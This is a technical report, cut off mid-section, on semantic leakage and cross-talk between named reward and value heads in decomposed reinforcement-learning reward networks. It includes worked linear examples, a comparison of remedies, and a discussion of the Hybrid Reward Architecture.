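# Semantic leakage between reward heads in decomposed reward networks

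## What reward heads are and what counts as leakage

A decomposed reward network learns a reward function made up of several named parts, called reward heads. Semantic leakage between heads is a fault in which a head named for one concern, such as energy use, also responds to another, such as collision risk, so its name no longer describes its output.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program controlling a robot, a game character or the like) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the standard account, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), the agent observes a state at each step, chooses an action according to its policy, and receives a number from a reward function. The goal is to learn the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted.

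Often that number is itself a sum. With K concerns, the additive form is

R = R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_K,

where each R_i is a reward component, named for a single concern. Take a robot that delivers parcels inside a hospital. R_1 pays for each metre gained towards the right door, R_2 subtracts points as the risk of hitting someone grows, and R_3 subtracts points for the charge that the motors draw. The robot is invented, but rewards of this shape are common. The simulated two-legged walker that MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked with earns points for moving forward and loses them for falling, for motor effort and for moving its head. *Graph-Operator World Models for Morphology-Parameter Generalization in Continuous Control* (2026) predicts reward as a sum of terms that cover progress, height,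 uprightness, body contact and actuator effort.

### Heads, trunk and gradients

A decomposed reward network has one output, called a head, for each component of the reward. A reward head predicts its component at the current step, while a value head predicts that component's discounted future sum under a given policy. The components sum to the total reward, and because expectations add, the value heads sum to the value of the total reward.

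The heads usually sit on shared layers, called the trunk. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues built a small network of this kind for a highway-driving game. It has 25 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and three linear heads, for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. The design is still used on physical robots. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) puts a value head for the task and another for grasping on one trunk.

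Training uses gradients to change a network's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error. Each head's gradient flows back through the trunk, so an error in predicting energy use also changes the features the collision head uses. Gradient stopping blocks that flow at a chosen point, so only the layers above it learn from the head's error.

### What the labels are for

An observer cannot tell from a single score why an agent chose an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses the example of a racing game. When the car swerves, an observer who sees only the total value cannot tell whether it turned towards the goal or away from an obstacle, but could tell from separate values for the two concerns.

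The evidence that such displays help people is decent but not uniform. Septon and colleagues asked participants to work out what several agents prioritised. People who saw bars for the separate components did better in the highway game (127 participants) and in Pacman (159). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied 124 non-experts who watched an agent play a strategy game. Only those who saw both the bars and saliency maps, which mark the inputs that mattered most, understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

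Labelled heads also let a designer change priorities. If the total reward is a weighted sum, w_1 R_1 + ... + w_K R_K, the weights are applied outside the components, so changing one does not alter any head's prediction target. MacGlashan and colleagues used this on an obstacle course for the walker, where agents fell so often early in training that they learned to stand still. Gradually raising the weight on falling from 0.01 to 1 led to more forward progress early in training. They acknowledge that value heads describe the agent's current policy and do not predict what it will do after retraining under new weights.

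Reward heads also help with debugging. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found value heads for pure penalties, such as the one for high velocity, that predicted large positive numbers. In the same game, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the predictions of the landing-bonus head went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations markedly improved the predictions.

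All of these uses presume that the energy head predicts energy use and nothing else.

### Leakage and cross-talk

Deciding whether a head fails that test requires a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The familiar measure, correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it misses other kinds of dependence. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) uses a test case built from a normally distributed variable Z and its absolute value |Z|. Their correlation is zero, even though Z determines |Z| exactly.

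Mutual information, written I(X; Y), detects such cases. It measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, usually in bits, and is zero only when X and Y are independent.

The definition of leakage comes from research on concept-based models, classifiers that first predict properties with human names (black wings, medium size) and then derive a label from them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states it as an inequality. Carried over to rewards, with P_i for the output of head i, head i leaks component j when

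I(P_i; R_j) > I(R_i; R_j).

For the robot, the energy head leaks if its output contains more information about collision risk than the true energy use does. Any information about collision risk that the true energy use carries is therefore not leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, likewise count only the information above the ground-truth level.

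Both sides of the inequality depend on the states used to compute them. If the true energy use always determines the collision risk in the data, then I(R_3; R_2) equals the whole uncertainty about R_2, and no head's information about R_2 can exceed it. Measured leakage is then zero whatever the network has learned. More generally, the more closely two concerns are related in a data set, the harder it is to detect leakage between them using that data.

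Cross-talk is the companion measure, and it asks for an intervention. It is the change in head i per unit change in component j while component i stays fixed:

cross-talk from j into i = (change in P_i) / (change in R_j), with R_i held constant.

Suppose a trolley parked beside the robot's path lowers R_2 by one point while the motors draw the same charge. If the energy head drops by 0.3, the cross-talk is 0.3, because a clean head's output would not change. Measuring this requires states in which one concern changes without the other. A simulator can often supply such states, but a fixed log of past trips may not.

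The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose energy use (R_3) and collision risk (R_2) are independent, each is either 0 or 1, and the energy head outputs R_3 + 0.001 R_2. An observer with enough decimal places can read the collision risk off that output without error, so leakage by the information measure is as large as it can be. Cross-talk is 0.001, too small to affect almost any decision. Information measures show whether a signal is present, while cross-talk gives its size and sign, which is mostly what someone needs before reweighting the heads.

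### Three situations that look alike

An energy head can be accurate even when its output rises and falls with collision risk. Narrow corridors make the robot brake and accelerate, which drains the battery, and they also bring it close to people. True energy use and true collision risk are therefore correlated, and an accurate energy head has to reproduce that correlation. This is not leakage, because the two sides of the inequality are equal. A training method that removed the correlation between the two heads would make an accurate head less accurate.

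Leakage proper occurs when a head's output carries excess information. For example, the robot uses exactly the same charge in an empty corridor and a crowded one, but the energy head gives them different values, which energy use cannot explain. High accuracy does not rule it out. Parisini and colleagues compared two image models that both scored 1.000 on their concepts and 1.000 on the final task. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model matched a reference classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 0.674 below the classifier's. That model's final stage depended on extra signal in the predictions that the true values do not contain.

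A head can also fail because a correlation it relies on stops holding. Suppose the energy head has learned to track corridor width. It is accurate in the old wing, where the robot trained, because the robot always uses more charge in narrow corridors there. The new wing has a wide, steep, empty ramp, where the motors work hard but the head predicts low consumption. This is usually called shortcut learning, and it can happen even if the head carried no excess information on the old wing's data.

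Researchers disagree on how far to separate leakage from shortcut learning. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as an instance of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts occur in neural networks generally, with or without named concepts, and that merging the two ideas obscures where shortcuts come from. The distinction seems worth keeping for reward heads, if only because the tests differ. A test for leakage in a head needs only one set of states, while finding a broken shortcut requires comparing two sets.

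Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is benign, and even necessary, when the named concepts omit something that the final answer depends on. This argument is weaker for a reward defined as the sum of its named components, because the list is complete. It would be stronger if the names were only a rough list of what people care about.

### Why the total hides the fault

Suppose that a network trains on the total reward alone. Take any quantity d, add it to one head and subtract it from another:

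(P_2 − d) + (P_3 + d) = P_2 + P_3.

The sum is unchanged, so anything computed from it is unchanged too, including the prediction error on the total. An agent that picks actions by the total picks the same actions and gets the same task return. The value of d can also differ from state to state. If d is half the collision penalty, for instance, the energy head holds half of another component, and no test on the total can detect this.

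*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) points out that requiring the heads' outputs to sum to the total reward R does little to constrain each head. With K heads, every head could output R/K, or one could output R and the rest zero.

Statisticians know the same problem from additive models, which predict a quantity as a sum of functions with one input each. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that only a constant can move between terms without changing the prediction when the inputs are unrelated, but whole functions can move when the inputs depend on each other. They fitted models to synthetic data in which one input was nearly a function of another, then replaced the input that truly affected the outcome with the other one. The prediction error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it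 varied between training runs, although the two models explain the data differently. Siems and colleagues give a time-series example in which a flexible model of daily and weekly rhythms fits well, but both terms contain rapid oscillations that cancel in the sum.

Reward heads on a shared trunk are less constrained than either. Each term of an additive model at least has its own input, whereas these heads all use the same features, so d can be any function of the state that those features support.

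The fault surfaces when somebody uses the heads for what they were meant for. Put weights on the two heads and the shift no longer cancels:

w_2 (P_2 − d) + w_3 (P_3 + d) = w_2 P_2 + w_3 P_3 + (w_3 − w_2) d.

With equal weights, the last term is zero. Suppose d is half the collision penalty. If the hospital doubles the weight on collisions, the effective penalty grows by half instead of doubling. If the hospital sets the energy weight to zero because the robot now runs on mains power, it also removes half of the collision penalty.

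### What separate labels change

Many systems avoid this ambiguity by recording each component separately and training each head on its own target. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains its value heads this way, with a loss that sums the squared errors of all the heads. If two heads are exact, moving an amount d from one to the other raises this loss by d² + d² = 2d², so training pushes d towards zero.

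It does so only on the training states. Where energy use and collision risk rise and fall together, features of either kind predict the energy labels about equally well, so the labels don't determine which features the energy head should use. This becomes a problem in states where the two no longer vary together, which the loss doesn't cover. When the network fitted only the total, the heads' errors had to cancel on the training states, but in these new states they don't have to. On the hospital's new ramp, for example, the energy head can be wrong while the collision head is right, which makes the total wrong too.

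Value heads have a further weakness because each head is trained to predict the reward just received plus its own estimate of future reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the positive values on penalty heads to this feedback loop. Early in training, the optimiser produced small positive errors, which entered the next targets and grew, even though every recorded reward for those components was zero or negative.

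One way to prevent leakage that the labels don't rule out is to restrict each head's inputs. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses random movements to estimate which dimensions of the robot's action affect each reward term, then hides the other dimensions from that term's value head. A head cannot learn a spurious link to an input it never receives. This protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and it requires reward terms that depend on different inputs. For example, the robot's speed could not be hidden from a head for energy use or a head for collision risk, because both depend on it.

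## A two-head example worked in numbers

In a trained robot, the causes of leakage are hard to separate. A linear network with two heads can be solved by hand, and it isolates two causes: a shared trunk that is too narrow, and training states in which the two concerns rise and fall together. The calculations are original to this report unless a source is cited.

In the hospital robot example, let x1 be the robot's true energy use and x2 its true collision risk. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8 because narrow corridors raise both. The energy head outputs P1 and the collision head outputs P2. Each head has correct labels for its own concern, and training minimises the sum of the two squared errors.

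R-squared (R²) is the share of a concern's variance that its head accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect head, 0 for a head that always outputs the average, and negative for a head that does worse than that. The covariance of two quantities with mean 0 is the average of their product. When both have variance 1, the covariance equals their correlation, so Cov(x1, x2) = 0.8.

### A trunk too narrow for two concerns

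Suppose the trunk passes on a single feature, h, so all a head can do is rescale it. If h = x1, the energy head is perfect and the collision head's best guess is 0.8 x1, which leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the variance in x2 unexplained. The sum h = x1 + x2 does better:

Var(h) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6

Cov(x1, h) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

best weight = 1.8 / 3.6 = 0.5

By symmetry the collision head gets the same weight, so both heads output 0.5(x1 + x2). The energy head's error is 0.5(x1 − x2), with variance 0.25(1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.1. The two heads' error variances add up to 0.2, and no other single feature gives a lower total.

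Each head has a high R² of 0.9, but the cross-talk is 0.5 in both directions, so the energy head moves as much for a unit of collision risk as for a unit of energy use. The energy head also leaks by the information measure. P1 has a correlation of 0.95 with collision risk, compared with 0.8 for true energy use. If the quantities are normally distributed, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so P1 shares 1.66 bits with collision risk, while true energy use shares 0.74.

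Once the correlation is gone, the error variance rises to 0.25(1 + 1) = 0.5 and R² drops to 0.5. On ramps like the one in the new wing, the correlation may reverse. At a correlation of −0.8, R² is 0.1.

The obvious fix is to add a second feature. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves that a linear trunk at least as wide as the number of tasks allows every head to match what it would have learned alone. The paper also shows that tasks with little data benefit from sharing, which is why designers keep trunks narrow anyway. On six sentence-classification tasks, the best shared network had a width of 100, while the best separate networks had a combined width of 1,205. Sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but it lowered accuracy at classifying questions by type from 85.7% to 78.7%.

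Changing the weights on the two errors shifts cross-talk from one head to the other, so it can't replace added width. If the energy head's error counts four times as much, the best single feature becomes roughly x1 + 0.22 x2. Cross-talk into the energy head falls from 0.5 to 0.18, but cross-talk into the collision head rises to 0.73.

Real trunks have hundreds of units, but width alone doesn't prevent leakage, because a head takes time to learn to separate the features. If a head has both x1 and x2 as features, and its weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent in small steps, it learns the sum x1 + x2 nine times as fast as the difference x1 − x2, since the sum has nine times the variance (3.6 against 0.4). When it has learned 95% of the sum, it has learned 28% of the difference, and the energy head outputs 0.62 x1 + 0.33 x2. The wide trunk behaves rather like the narrow one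 until training has run for much longer.

Features learned without labels show a similar pattern. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, most of them to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. In one data set, object size and viewing angle rose together. Even the best-separated of 180 models trained on strongly correlated versions of this data mixed size and angle. One of its numbers followed their common trend and another followed the smaller departures from it, much like x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. A few labels were enough to correct such a model afterwards, which suggests that it still contained the information about each factor.

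### Correlated states without a shared trunk

Each head now has its own encoder, so the heads share no layers. Both encoders receive the same two inputs. One is a noisy meter reading, u = x1 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25 and is unrelated to anything else. The other is x2, which the robot's sensors measure exactly.

The energy head outputs a u + b x2. At the least-squares solution its error has no covariance with either input, which gives two equations:

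1.25 a + 0.8 b = 1

0.8 a + b = 0.8

Substituting b = 0.8 − 0.8a into the upper equation gives 0.61a = 0.36, so a = 0.59 and b = 0.33. Although the head has its own encoder and its own correct labels, it still picks up a third of a unit of collision risk.

Training has not failed here, since the meter is noisy and collision risk does help to predict energy use in these data. A head restricted to the meter would output 0.8u, with an R² of 0.80, while the head that also uses x2 reaches 0.85. When the correlation disappears, the restricted head stays at 0.80 and the other drops to 0.64. Whether the gain of 0.05 justifies a possible loss of 0.16 depends on how likely the robot is to meet states without the correlation.

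The collision head stays clean. It sees its own concern exactly, so its best weights are 0 on the meter and 1 on x2. Leakage here runs from the well-measured concern into the badly measured one. For correlation r and noise variance v, the weight on the wrong concern is

b = r v / (1 + v − r²).

The weight on collision risk, b, is zero when the meter is perfect. At v = 0.45 the energy head weights both inputs equally, and above that it weights collision risk more than its own meter. Improving the meter from v = 0.25 to v = 0.05 lowers b from 0.33 to 0.10.

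Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) work through nearly the same case in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise on both inputs. Their least-squares solution gives a weight of 0.81 to the right input and 0.14 to the wrong one. It explains 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% once the correlation is gone. They also point out that the predictions are more strongly correlated than the true values, a symptom that is easy to check. In the robot example, the two heads correlate at 0.87 and the true concerns at 0.8.

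A similar pattern appears in ArmoRM, a reward model for language with 19 named heads. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores, compared with 0.85 between the ratings in the data set. The scores are more strongly correlated than the ratings in four of the six pairs compared. Because the scores and ratings come from different texts, this is only weak evidence of leakage.

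### Orthogonal head weights

A common idea is to make the heads' weight vectors orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. What this does to the outputs follows from one formula. If the trunk's features have covariance matrix S and the heads have weight vectors w1 and w2, then

Cov(P1, P2) = w1′ S w2,

where the prime turns a column into a row. The dot product w1′w2 leaves out S. Take a trunk whose two features are exactly x1 and x2, with w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). The weights are orthogonal, and the product picks out the off-diagonal entry of S, which is 0.8. The outputs therefore correlate at 0.8. Here that is the right answer, because both heads are perfect.

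So orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated outputs. The forum post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim?* also found this in ArmoRM, whose head weights are nearly orthogonal even though its safety and honesty scores correlate at 0.86.

They don't prevent leakage either. In the noisy-meter case, suppose both heads share a trunk wide enough for two features. The trunk can compute 0.59u + 0.33 x2 as one feature and x2 as the other. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) then reproduce the leaking solution exactly. The penalty constrains the heads only if the trunk is frozen, and its effect then depends on which features the trunk contains.

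The exception is when the weight vectors are principal components of the features, here the directions x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. They are then orthogonal, and the outputs are uncorrelated too. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) builds reward heads from principal components. But such heads don't correspond to named concerns, so a hospital could not set the penalty for collisions by adjusting a head for "energy plus risk".

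### Penalising correlation between outputs

A stricter penalty acts on the outputs themselves, as one of the two penalties in *ODIN* (2024), a language reward model with heads for quality and length, does. Start from the perfect heads, P1 = x1 and P2 = x2, and require their correlation to be zero. If the energy head stays as it is, the best the collision head can do is

P2 = x2 − 0.8 x1.

The head x2 − 0.8x1 has covariance 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with x1, as required. Its variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and its covariance with x2, its own concern, is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Its correlation with x2 is therefore 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, down from 1, and R² falls from 1 to 0.36.

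The penalty has also created cross-talk where there was none. At a fixed collision risk, an extra unit of energy use now lowers the collision head's output by 0.8. The information measure does not detect this, because for normally distributed quantities P2 carries no information about energy use, although true collision risk carries some. This kind of subtraction makes more sense for removing a known bias. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) uses it to remove the correlation between ArmoRM's other scores and verbosity.

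The heads can share the loss of accuracy equally, but they cannot avoid it entirely. With P1 = 1.33 x1 − 0.67 x2 and P2 = 1.33 x2 − 0.67 x1, each has an R² of 0.8. Funke and colleagues prove that if two attributes share information, forcing their representations to be independent makes at least one representation lose information about its own attribute. In their noisy example, the variance explained fell from 91.9% to 69.8% even on the training distribution.

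The penalty also fails to repair either of the leaking networks. With the noisy meter and an unchanged collision head, it turns the energy head into 0.59u − 0.47 x2. The cross-talk changes sign and grows, and R² drops from 0.85 to 0.21. In the narrow trunk, both heads are multiples of one feature, so they are perfectly correlated, and the penalty can remove that correlation only by switching one head off so that it outputs a constant.

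Funke and colleagues instead propose targeting independence among states that share the same true value of a concern. Among states with the same energy use, collision risk still varies, and so does the collision head. If the energy head must be independent of the collision head within that group, it cannot put any weight on x2. The best remaining choice is 0.8u, which has an R² of 0.80 with or without the correlation. This penalty does not penalize the perfect heads, because x1 is constant within each group.

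They also tried it on photographs of faces, using training data in which most men smiled and most women did not. Ordinary training led to misjudging 49% of non-smiling men, and the conditional penalty reduced that to 25%. Their training method works only with labels that have separate categories, so a designer would have to divide a continuous quantity such as energy use into bands. The method also needs more computation as the number of concerns and categories grows. The penalty does not help the narrow trunk, because with one feature the only way to satisfy it is again to switch off a head.

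### Stopping gradients and separating encoders

Gradient stopping determines which head trains the trunk. If the energy head alone trains the narrow trunk, with exact inputs, the feature becomes x1 and the energy head predicts perfectly. The collision head receives only this feature, so its best output is 0.8 x1.

The collision-risk head contains no information about collision risk beyond what energy use predicts, but its R² of 0.64 on the training data could lead a designer to mistake it for a mediocre but genuine predictor. Once energy use and collision risk are no longer correlated, its error variance is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so its R² is −0.64 and a constant would do better. Gradient stopping has protected the other head but left this one unreliable. Whether that is acceptable depends on which head matters more, and few hospitals would choose to give up accuracy on collision risk.

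With the noisy meter, stopping the collision head's gradient leaves the energy head's weight on x2 at 0.33, because that weight comes from the energy head's own training signal.

Separate encoders completely fix the problem caused by the narrow trunk. With exact inputs, one encoder learns x1 and the other learns x2, so neither head has to use a compromise between them. Separate encoders don't help in the noisy-meter case, which already had them.

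Some evidence from language models suggests that separate training doesn't guarantee separate features. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the most important neurons in a reward model trained only on helpfulness with those in one trained only on harmlessness. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. This overlap doesn't establish leakage, because two accurate heads may need some of the same features, but it does show that training on different labels wasn't enough to make the models rely on separate neurons.

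Separating the heads also prevents them from learning from each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained heads for attributes such as correctness and verbosity on a 7-billion-parameter language model. These heads scored 66.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained alone and 79.9 when they shared a trunk with a head for overall preference. Sharing the trunk was not the only reason for the gain, because the preference head added 40,000 training examples, which the attribute heads could benefit from through the shared trunk.

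### Changing the training data

If the designer collects states in which energy use and collision risk vary independently, the equations for the noisy meter become 1.25a = 1 and b = 0, so the energy head outputs 0.8u regardless of collision risk. The robot can collect such states by driving through narrow corridors at night, when they are empty, and through wide halls at visiting time. Besides requiring this extra driving, the change lowers R² in the old, correlated states from 0.85 to 0.80, because the head no longer uses collision risk, which helps predict energy use there.

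Halving the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the weight on x2 from 0.33 to 0.09, a reduction of nearly three quarters. A designer can therefore remove most of the leakage without eliminating the correlation.

The narrow trunk is still a problem with better data, in which x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. Its one feature can account for only half of their combined variance, and every mixture of the two accounts for the same amount. Training may produce a feature that uses x1 alone, which gives the collision head no useful information, or one that uses the sum, which gives both heads an R² of 0.5 and cross-talk of 0.5.

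The table sets each remedy against the two causes. R² refers to the data used for training.

| Remedy | Narrow shared trunk, exact inputs | Correlated states, noisy energy meter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-talk 0.5 in both heads; R² 0.9 | Cross-talk 0.33 in the energy head; R² 0.85 |
| Orthogonal head weights | Switches one head off | No effect if the trunk is shared, wide and trainable |
| Zero correlation between outputs | Switches one head off | Energy head's cross-talk becomes −0.47; R² 0.21 |
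| Independence at fixed true values | Switches one head off | Cures it; R² 0.80 |
| Gradient stopping (energy head trains the trunk) | Energy head clean; collision head becomes 0.8 x1 | No effect on the energy head |
| Separate encoders | Cures it; R² 1 for both heads | No effect |
| Decorrelated training data | Cross-talk up to 0.5, or one head without any signal | Cures it; R² 0.80 |

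## The Hybrid Reward Architecture and its labelled value heads

To choose an action, an agent needs to predict everything that follows, so control systems often label value heads instead of reward heads. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential design of this kind, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA). HRA was meant to speed up learning, and researchers later used its heads for explanation.

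The designer splits the reward by hand into components and gives each one a value head. Q_k(s, a) is head k's estimate of the discounted sum of future values of component k after the agent takes action a in state s. The heads may share their lower layers. To act, the agent adds the heads' estimates for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. A reward can be split in infinitely many ways. Van Seijen and colleagues recommend making each component depend on only a few features of the state, because the resulting value functions are easier to learn.

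### Fruit and ghosts

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of them filled at random in each episode. The agent earned 1 point per fruit and had 300 steps to collect all five. The network had 110 binary inputs for the agent's position and the fruit, a hidden layer of 250 units, and ten heads, one per location. HRA was compared with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns a single value for each action. The DQN used the same network but was trained only on the sum of the heads. HRA clearly outperformed the DQN.

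Van Seijen and colleagues then restricted the input to each head. In the variant HRA+1, a head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present, which improved performance further. In HRA+2, each head was also given the states that end its task, so it did not have to learn that these states have a value of zero. The remaining input was simple enough that they could drop the hidden layer, which turned each head into a lookup table, and performance rose sharply. HRA+3 trained the heads on reaching each location, whether or not fruit was there.

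This is early evidence that restricting inputs improves performance, but only indirect evidence about leakage. In HRA+1, the head for one fruit cannot respond to another fruit, which rules out that form of leakage. But the experiment compared the agents' performance, not the heads' outputs, so the improvement may have come from removing inputs that acted as noise, whether or not the unrestricted heads had leaked.

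The same restricted network made DQN worse, probably because the best route depends on where all the fruit is. The optimal total value therefore isn't a sum of ten functions that each depend on a single fruit. HRA did best when its heads predicted what a randomly moving agent would collect, and the chance of such an agent reaching one fruit depends little on where the others are. Restricting a head's inputs therefore helps only if its correct output doesn't depend on what the designer removes. Later methods learn such restrictions as masks.

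The second experiment used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate component for every pellet, fruit and ghost. HRA scored 25,304 points from the usual fixed start and 23,770 from random starting points. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning methods had reached 6,673 and 2,251. Separating the inputs alone did not produce this gain. A3C, a standard learning method without labelled heads, scored 2,423 from the fixed start when each type of object had its own input channel, and 2,168 from ordinary pixels.

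These scores provide little evidence about heads on a shared trunk, because the Ms. Pac-Man agent had no shared trunk. It learned about 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one location on a map, and stored each as a table of roughly a thousand states. The result supports separating value functions by hand in a game where the designers could list every object.

The labels did help the designers repair the agent. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, and the agent struggled to finish levels. The designers rescaled the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. They could correct the weighting without retraining the value functions because the ghosts had their own heads.

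### When a value head should depend on other concerns

A value head predicts future reward under a policy that is normally optimized for the total reward. The correct collision value therefore depends on the robot's reward for progress, even if the collision head has no faults.

Suppose the hospital robot stands at a junction. A crowded corridor takes 5 steps to the delivery point and carries an expected collision penalty of 2, already discounted. An empty detour takes 10 steps and carries none. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delivery bonus B, the two routes are worth

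corridor: 0.9⁵ B − 2 = 0.59 B − 2

detour: 0.9¹⁰ B = 0.35 B.

At B = 5 the detour is better (1.74 against 0.95), so the correct collision value at the junction is 0. At B = 10 the corridor is better (3.90 against 3.49), so the correct collision value is −2. The collision reward is the same in both cases, but the collision value changes because the higher progress reward makes the riskier route the better one.

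Correct forecasts can also be correlated because of the environment's layout. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a maze in which an agent that reaches one coloured reward can no longer reach the other. Their method, which learns the joint distribution of the returns, correctly learned that a high return from one colour goes with a low return from the other.

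For a value head, leakage has to be defined relative to the true future sum of its component's rewards under the policy whose returns the head predicts, not relative to the component's reward at the current step. Only information beyond that sum is leakage. Cross-talk likewise has to be measured with the policy and the true component value held fixed.

### Each head's own best action, or the common one

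Which policy a head forecasts depends on its training target. HRA's main version uses

target for head k = R_k + γ max_a′ Q_k(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over head k alone, so the target assumes that from the next step on, the agent will do whatever is best for component k. The alternative is to use one action for every head:

target for head k = R_k + γ Q_k(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ maximises the sum of all the heads.

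With HRA's target, the collision head estimates how safe the robot could be if safety were its only goal, whereas a target that uses the common action makes the head estimate how safe the robot will be while also pursuing its other goals.

HRA's heads can produce forecasts that cannot all come true. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or stay put. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, going to a goal is worth 1, but staying put appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because one head's value is calculated as if the agent will go to goal 1 next and the other's as if it will go to goal 2. The agent therefore stays put forever. With these two rewards, this happens whenever γ exceeds 0.5, and adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't prevent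 it.

Laroche and colleagues compared three ways of training the heads in a maze game with fruit and two ghosts. When each head learned the value of following its own best actions, the agent got stuck if the discount factor γ was high. With a low γ, it scored well but became very unstable once noise was added. When each head learned the value of moving at random, the agent collected fruit near the ghosts inefficiently because the heads overestimated the danger there. When each head learned the value of following the heads' common action, the agent scored well and tolerated the noise.

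Russell and Zimdars described the problem before HRA, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They reported that separate learners reach the best overall policy if each learns from the action the whole agent takes next, but not if each assumes its own best action. Juozapaitis and colleagues later proved that, with lookup tables, learning from the whole agent's next action leads to both the best overall policy and the correct value for every component.

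They also showed how the wrong target affects the labels. In Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, they could calculate the true component values. The common-action heads ended up with almost no error, while HRA's heads remained far off. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold head predicted a reward for every action except the one that took the treasure, because an agent rewarded only for gold could still go back for some, but the HRA agent never did.

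This phantom gold appears because HRA's target trains the gold head to predict what a pure gold-seeker would collect, which differs from what the agent will collect. It is not leakage, since each component had its own linear network with no shared layers, and the gold head was predicting only gold. If anything, the target shields a head from the other rewards, because a change in the treasure reward doesn't alter what a pure gold-seeker would collect.

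Septon and colleagues found evidence that explanations help, but they updated each head separately, as in HRA. Their bars helped people rank an agent's priorities, but that does not show that the bars accurately forecast what the agent would collect.

Later systems mostly use the common action. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-legged robot with hybrid and dynamic policy gradient (HDPG). Its six value heads, for concerns such as gait, motor torque and falling, share every layer but the last, and all use the action that the robot's current policy would take next. On a simulated walker, splitting the value into heads raised the average score from 2,399 to 3,162, although the standard deviation across ten runs was above 1,100 in both cases. The experiment compared several heads with one and did not test the common action against HRA's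 target. Zhang and colleagues also use the common action, and their method matched or beat HRA on six Atari games, but it also learns whole distributions of returns, so the results can't be attributed to the target alone.

The common action has a drawback for anyone who wants to restrict inputs, because under a policy that plans a route through all the fruit, the value of one fruit depends on where the others are. A head that doesn't receive the other positions can't estimate that value exactly. Laroche and colleagues guarantee convergence for common-action heads only if every head receives the full state. Restricted heads still did well in their maze game, but without that guarantee.

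### Many heads on one trunk

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used method for continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains a policy (the actor) alongside networks that estimate the value of its actions (the critics), and it gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted it to labelled heads as SAC-D, which has one value head for each reward component and one for the bonus. All the heads estimate value under the same policy.

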